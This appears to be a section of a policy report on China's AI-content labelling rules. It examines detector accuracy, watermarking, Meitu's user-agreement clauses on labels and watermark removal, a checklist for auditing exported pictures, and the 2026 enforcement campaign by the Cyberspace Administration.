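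A platform can confirm a picture's AI origin only if the record of it stays in the file and the platform reads it. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested this on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for *Drowning in AI Slop*. They made 17 photorealistic images and videos with ten AI tools, uploaded them on 21 September 2026 and checked for automatic labels a day later. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61 per cent), although 15 of the 17 files contained machine-readable signals. Files from Kling, a Chinese generator, had AI signals in their metadata and a visible watermark, but the platforms labelled only one of seven Kling uploads. When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone.

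The test was small and did not cover Chinese social networks, so it does not measure compliance with Article 6. It is better evidence of what can happen to a picture's metadata on foreign platforms, which have little reason to look for a Chinese record. A picture uploaded to one of these platforms and later shared again in China may have no record left for a Chinese platform to find.

The platform then depends on the user's honesty or on detection software. TC260 consulted on a guide to detection that would support the "suspected" category, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closed consultation on Guidelines for Detecting AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). But current detectors are not very reliable on images circulating online. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had appeared online and 638 genuine photographs.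 On average, ten visual detectors detected 28 per cent of the AI images and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the photographs. General-purpose AI models did better, and the best, Gemini-3.8-Flash, detected 60 per cent of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of the photographs.

When most uploads are genuine, even a modest rate of false alarms can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. Suppose a platform checks 1,000 pictures that have no record, and AI made 100 of them. At the average rates for the visual detectors, it would correctly flag about 28 pictures and wrongly flag about 104. At Gemini's rates, the figures would be 60 and 14. Everyday uploads may be easier to judge than the images in this benchmark, which focuses on those shared in connection with news events and public claims.

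Retouched portraits are probably among the harder images to detect. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) reports that detectors struggle with small altered areas and with edits that preserve the surrounding light and texture. A carefully narrowed jaw can fit both descriptions. In one of the paper's comparisons, the best of three detectors scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Compressing the images made almost no difference, so the difficulty seems to come from the edits themselves.

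Labelling mistakes can also harm people who used no AI. *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's news app 央视新闻, covers a Beijing Internet Court case in which a user sued a platform for treating original work as unlabelled AI content. Article 6 requires only a notice on suspected content, but according to the report, platforms may also limit the reach of unlabelled AI content, take it down or restrict the account.

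### What a watermark would add

A digital watermark is optional, but a platform could still read it after the metadata is gone. The standard sets no format for it. In the upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could read generally survived the platforms' processing, while most others did not.

Young and colleagues recommend combining a watermark with signed metadata. The watermark needs to hold only a reference number that points to a full record stored elsewhere. Meitu could put the ProduceID in the watermark, and a platform could use it to retrieve the record from Meitu. This would be most useful for the copies supplied under Article 9, which have no visible text label.

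Watermarking is also practical for edited photographs. IT之家 (2026) reports in *肉眼不可见* that Apple's version 27.2 systems add Google's SynthID watermark to pictures from certain AI tools, including Clean Up and Extend in the Photos app, even when the user started with a real photograph. For companies without their own system, Li, He and colleagues (2025) at Shanghai AI Laboratory released *UniMark*, free software that adds both visible labels and hidden watermarks. It works on finished pictures, so Meitu could use it for images from other companies' models as well. But at its release, the software could not yet write metadata labels, the one mark that Chinese law requires on all such files.

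Without a common format, a platform would need a way to read each company's watermark. Young and colleagues also warn that attackers can exploit public detectors, so companies need extra safeguards before they open theirs to the public.

Watermarks may work better on some pictures than on others, because the strength of the signal depends on an image's colours, texture and fine detail (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026, *Who Gets Flagged?*). Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues found no published study of whether detection differs with the people shown or the visual tradition of the picture. The main robustness benchmark also leaves out the compression WeChat uses. Smoothed skin has little fine texture, so beauty portraits could be harder to watermark. Meitu could check this by testing a watermark on its own filters, across skin tones and at different strengths, before relying on it.

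## Checking what Meitu's apps do

The user agreements for Meitu's apps are the easiest evidence to obtain on how the company labels pictures. Article 8 of the Labelling Measures, in the English text held by AGORA, requires providers to explain their labelling methods and styles clearly in their user agreements and to tell users to read the labelling requirements carefully. An agreement alone does not prove that an exported picture has a label, but anyone can check the picture against it.

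### What Wink's terms promise

The mainland terms for Meitu's video-retouching app, the *Meitu Wink用户协议* (Meitu, 2026), are effective from 30 September 2026. In clause 6, the company promises to tell users that AI made the content by putting a conspicuous notice in the lower-left corner of generated images. Clause 7 requires users to mark AI content conspicuously when they use or publish it. An English version, effective from 29 August 2025, three days before the Labelling Measures took effect, contains the same two clauses.

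The labelling standard allows a label in the lower-left corner. Clause 6 also seems broader than the law, which requires visible words only where a picture might mislead the public. Read literally, the clause covers even a generated cartoon that nobody would take for a photograph. But it begins by stating that its purpose is to prevent confusion, so Meitu could argue that it covers only pictures that might confuse people.

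It is harder to tell what the clause means for retouching, because it refers to "generated" images and the agreement does not specify whether a photograph becomes one when AI smooths the skin. The gap is bigger for video, since Wink is mainly a video editor but clause 6 covers only text and images. Users cannot learn from the agreement whether Wink adds the opening-frame label that the standard requires for video.

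Clause 6 meets Article 8 only in part. It gives the label's position but not its wording or size, and the word "conspicuous" only repeats the legal requirement. The agreement does not mention metadata labels. Article 8 arguably requires it to, because Article 3 of the Measures defines labelling as including both explicit and implicit labels. Meitu could reply that "styles" suggests visible marks, and that users do not normally notice implicit labels. However, a platform may put an AI notice beside a lightly smoothed picture because of its metadata, and Wink's terms do not warn users about this.

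The agreement does not mention copies without a visible label either. If Wink supplies them under Article 9, clause 7 covers the user's labelling duty, and clause 15 makes users responsible for improper use of AI content. Together, these clauses might meet Article 9's notice requirement, but users would not learn from them that they could ask for such a copy.

Wink's terms also describe the Meitu Community, which Xiamen Hongtian Chuangshi Technology provides inside both Wink and Meitu Xiuxiu. Users share content and editing templates there, so it looks like a distribution platform. Article 10 requires users who publish AI content on such a platform to declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Wink's agreement tells users to mark AI content but does not mention a function for doing so.

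### Meitu's other apps

Meitu's wording is more precise for Kaipai (开拍), its video app with a teleprompter, AI-written scripts and digital presenters. The app's *Terms of Service* (2025) include a Chinese agreement in which Meitu promises to add the watermark "AI生成" in the lower-right corner of works generated from the user's input. The watermark's wording meets the standard, and "works" (作品) is broad enough to include video.

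A later Chinese agreement, part of Meitu's *Terms of Service* for the same app, drops this promise. Like Wink's clause 6, it describes a notice in the lower-left corner without giving the notice's wording or mentioning video, so it gives users less of the information that Article 8 requires than the earlier version did. Kaipai's terms are still better than Wink's in one respect, because both versions expressly forbid users to delete, alter or hide the AI labels that Meitu has added. Wink's agreement has no such clause, although the law forbids users to do this anyway.

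Wink's mainland terms are easy to find online, but those for Meitu Xiuxiu, BeautyCam, WHEE and Meitu Design Studio are not. BeautyCam does have a separate mainland agreement, since Meitu's terms for a paid BeautyCam membership (*美颜相机紫钻VIP服务协议*) refer to it. The matching clauses in Wink and Kaipai suggest that Meitu reuses a standard text. The other four apps may well have it too, but that is a guess. A user who wants to know what Meitu promises for a WHEE portrait can look for the agreement inside the app.

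By contrast, Meitu's international *Terms of Service* (2025) for the Meitu app, last modified on 11 December 2025, have a ten-clause addendum on AI with no clause on labelling. The addendum covers matters such as privacy, accuracy and responsibility for content. The main terms bar users from posting content with its ownership markings removed, as do Meitu's *Terms of Service* (2025) for the international version of BeautyCam. Ownership markings identify who holds the rights in a picture, rather than whether AI made it.

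The clause's absence is probably lawful under the Chinese rules if, as OCPL's analysis suggests, those rules do not apply to services offered only abroad. It also does not prove that exports from the international app lack labels. The international terms have special provisions for users in the European Union, where the duty to add machine-readable marks began on 2 August 2026, almost eight months after Meitu last modified the terms. Meitu may have added such marks to the files without updating the terms.

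### Tools that remove watermarks

Clause 8 of Wink's agreement lists watermark removal among the app's features. On its desktop product page, Meitu also advertises an AI tool that can "quickly remove watermarks, text, logos", as well as people and blemishes. A visible AI label is a short piece of text on a picture, so this description would cover it.

Article 10 forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, fabricate or conceal AI labels, or to provide tools or services for others to do so. Whether Meitu's removal tools break this rule depends on how "maliciously" is interpreted.

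On a narrow reading, the ban on tools does not cover Meitu's watermark-removal tool, because the ban refers back to malicious conduct and such tools have many innocent uses, such as taking an old logo off a shop's own product photograph or a date stamp off a family picture. Meitu advertises the tool for watermarks in general, not for AI labels. Wink's terms also forbid users to publish content with rights markings deleted, which suggests that Meitu intends the feature for pictures that users are entitled to alter.

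A broader reading would take account of what Meitu can foresee. The company promises to put a text label on generated images and also offers a tool for erasing text, so it must expect some users to erase the label with the tool. The Measures do not define malice. If malice includes knowing about likely misuse and doing nothing to prevent it, a removal tool without safeguards could breach Article 10.

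The narrow reading fits the wording better. A broader one could ban almost any photo editor, since even a cropping tool can remove a label from a corner. But the narrow reading helps Meitu more than its users, because Article 18 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions also forbids people to delete these labels, even without malice. Someone who erases the label from a WHEE portrait only because it spoils the composition might comply with Article 10 and still break Article 18. The lawful route is to ask Meitu for an unlabelled copy, if it offers one.

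Meitu could make this kind of misuse harder. According to clause 8, Wink sends pictures to the company's servers for watermark removal. Meitu could check each file there for an AIGC record and, if it finds one, either refuse to erase the visible AI label or restore it afterwards. The edited picture should have a metadata label in any case, because Meitu has used AI to alter it. A platform could use that label to identify the picture as AI content even if the visible one had been removed.

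### A checklist for an exported picture

Anyone with the app and ordinary image software can check whether an export matches the law and Meitu's terms.

1. Save the picture from the app at full size and keep the original file, not a screenshot. Write down the app's version, the tool and the date.
2. Look along the edges and in the corners for a visible label with compliant wording, such as "AI生成".
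3. Measure the height of the characters in pixels and divide it by the picture's shortest side. The result should reach the 5 per cent minimum in the labelling standard. On a picture of 1500 by 2000 pixels, characters 60 pixels high come to 4 per cent and are too small.
4. Open the file's metadata and look for the AIGC record, with the value 1 under "Label" and entries for the provider and the picture's number.
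5. Compare the result with the app's user agreement. In a generated image from Wink, the notice should be in the lower-left corner.

If a realistic portrait made from a text prompt has no visible text label, that is strong evidence of a breach, unless the user asked for an unlabelled copy. A missing label proves little on a lightly smoothed selfie, where the compulsory AIGC record is the better test.

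The most informative test would export the same photograph three times, once with a simple crop, once with AI smoothing and once with the face heavily reshaped, along with a portrait generated from a prompt. Comparing how the four files are labelled would show where Meitu itself draws the line between retouching and generation, which its published terms leave open. The results would hold only for the tools and app version tested, since Meitu can change its export settings in any update.

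### App stores and regulators

App stores carry out the first official check. Under Article 7, a store must ask a developer whether its app provides generative AI services and, if so, check the labelling materials. The article does not require the store to generate a picture and inspect the file, so a developer could pass the review with a well-written description of its labels even if a fault in the app left them off. An effect added after the review could also produce unlabelled images.

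Huawei has gone further by adding a special review of generative AI filings and labels to its app store, according to the Cyberspace Administration's summary of 6 July 2026. In its summary of 2 September, the regulator reported that Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo were also spot-checking apps already in their stores. These checks could find faults that appear after the first review, but the regulator did not say whether the stores measure labels or read the metadata.

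Article 13 leaves enforcement to the authorities for the internet, telecommunications, public security and broadcasting, but sets no fine of its own. The penalty for a missing label depends on which other laws and rules those authorities apply, which makes it difficult for a company or user to predict.

### The 2026 campaign

In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration began a national campaign against the misuse of AI (清朗·整治AI应用乱象). The first stage dealt partly with the companies that supply AI services. It targeted failures to label synthetic content, models not filed with the authorities, weak safety checks and data poisoning (planting misleading material for AI systems to learn from or use). According to the July summary, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and AI agents. They also acted against more than 26,000 accounts and removed over 1,300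 AI-related goods from sale.

These numbers show that the campaign was large, but not how strictly the authorities enforced labelling. The regulator did not break down the 14,000 products by fault, so missing labels might account for most of them or very few. The Chinese term for "dealt with" (处置) could also mean either that a company had to correct a fault or that it lost its app.

Local internet offices did much of this work. Guangdong combined technical scans with manual review, on-site supervision and formal talks with companies. Jiangsu opened a channel for public complaints that expressly covered missing AI labels, and the national regulator set up a page for reporting AI misuse. A user who finds an unlabelled export could report it, with evidence, through a channel like these. Meitu is based in Xiamen, Fujian, but neither summary describes what Fujian's internet office did.

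The second stage focused on harmful content, including false information, impersonation and material that could hurt children. It still covered labelling, and the regulator reported that Doubao, Yuanbao and other AI services had strengthened their labels. By 2 September the authorities had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps and over 49,000 accounts, according to the September summary.

The regulator's published examples give some idea of its priorities. In one group, people used AI to swap faces and voices, imitated public figures in pictures and videos, and made money from the results. The authorities acted against the accounts that posted this material, but the regulator did not name the apps used to make it. Another group concerned AI services whose agents produced sexual content or other material harmful to minors. Operators that refused to correct the problem faced warnings,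 fines, removal from app stores or closure. None of the examples concerned a missing label alone, so they do not show what penalty Meitu would face for one.

Meitu's name does not appear in either summary. The regulator partly masked the names of the offending apps and accounts in September, but none is recognisable as Meitu's. Meitu's absence is weak evidence that its labels comply, because the published cases are a small selection from thousands. The regulator could have ordered Meitu to correct a fault without publishing the case, or might never have tested files exported from its apps.
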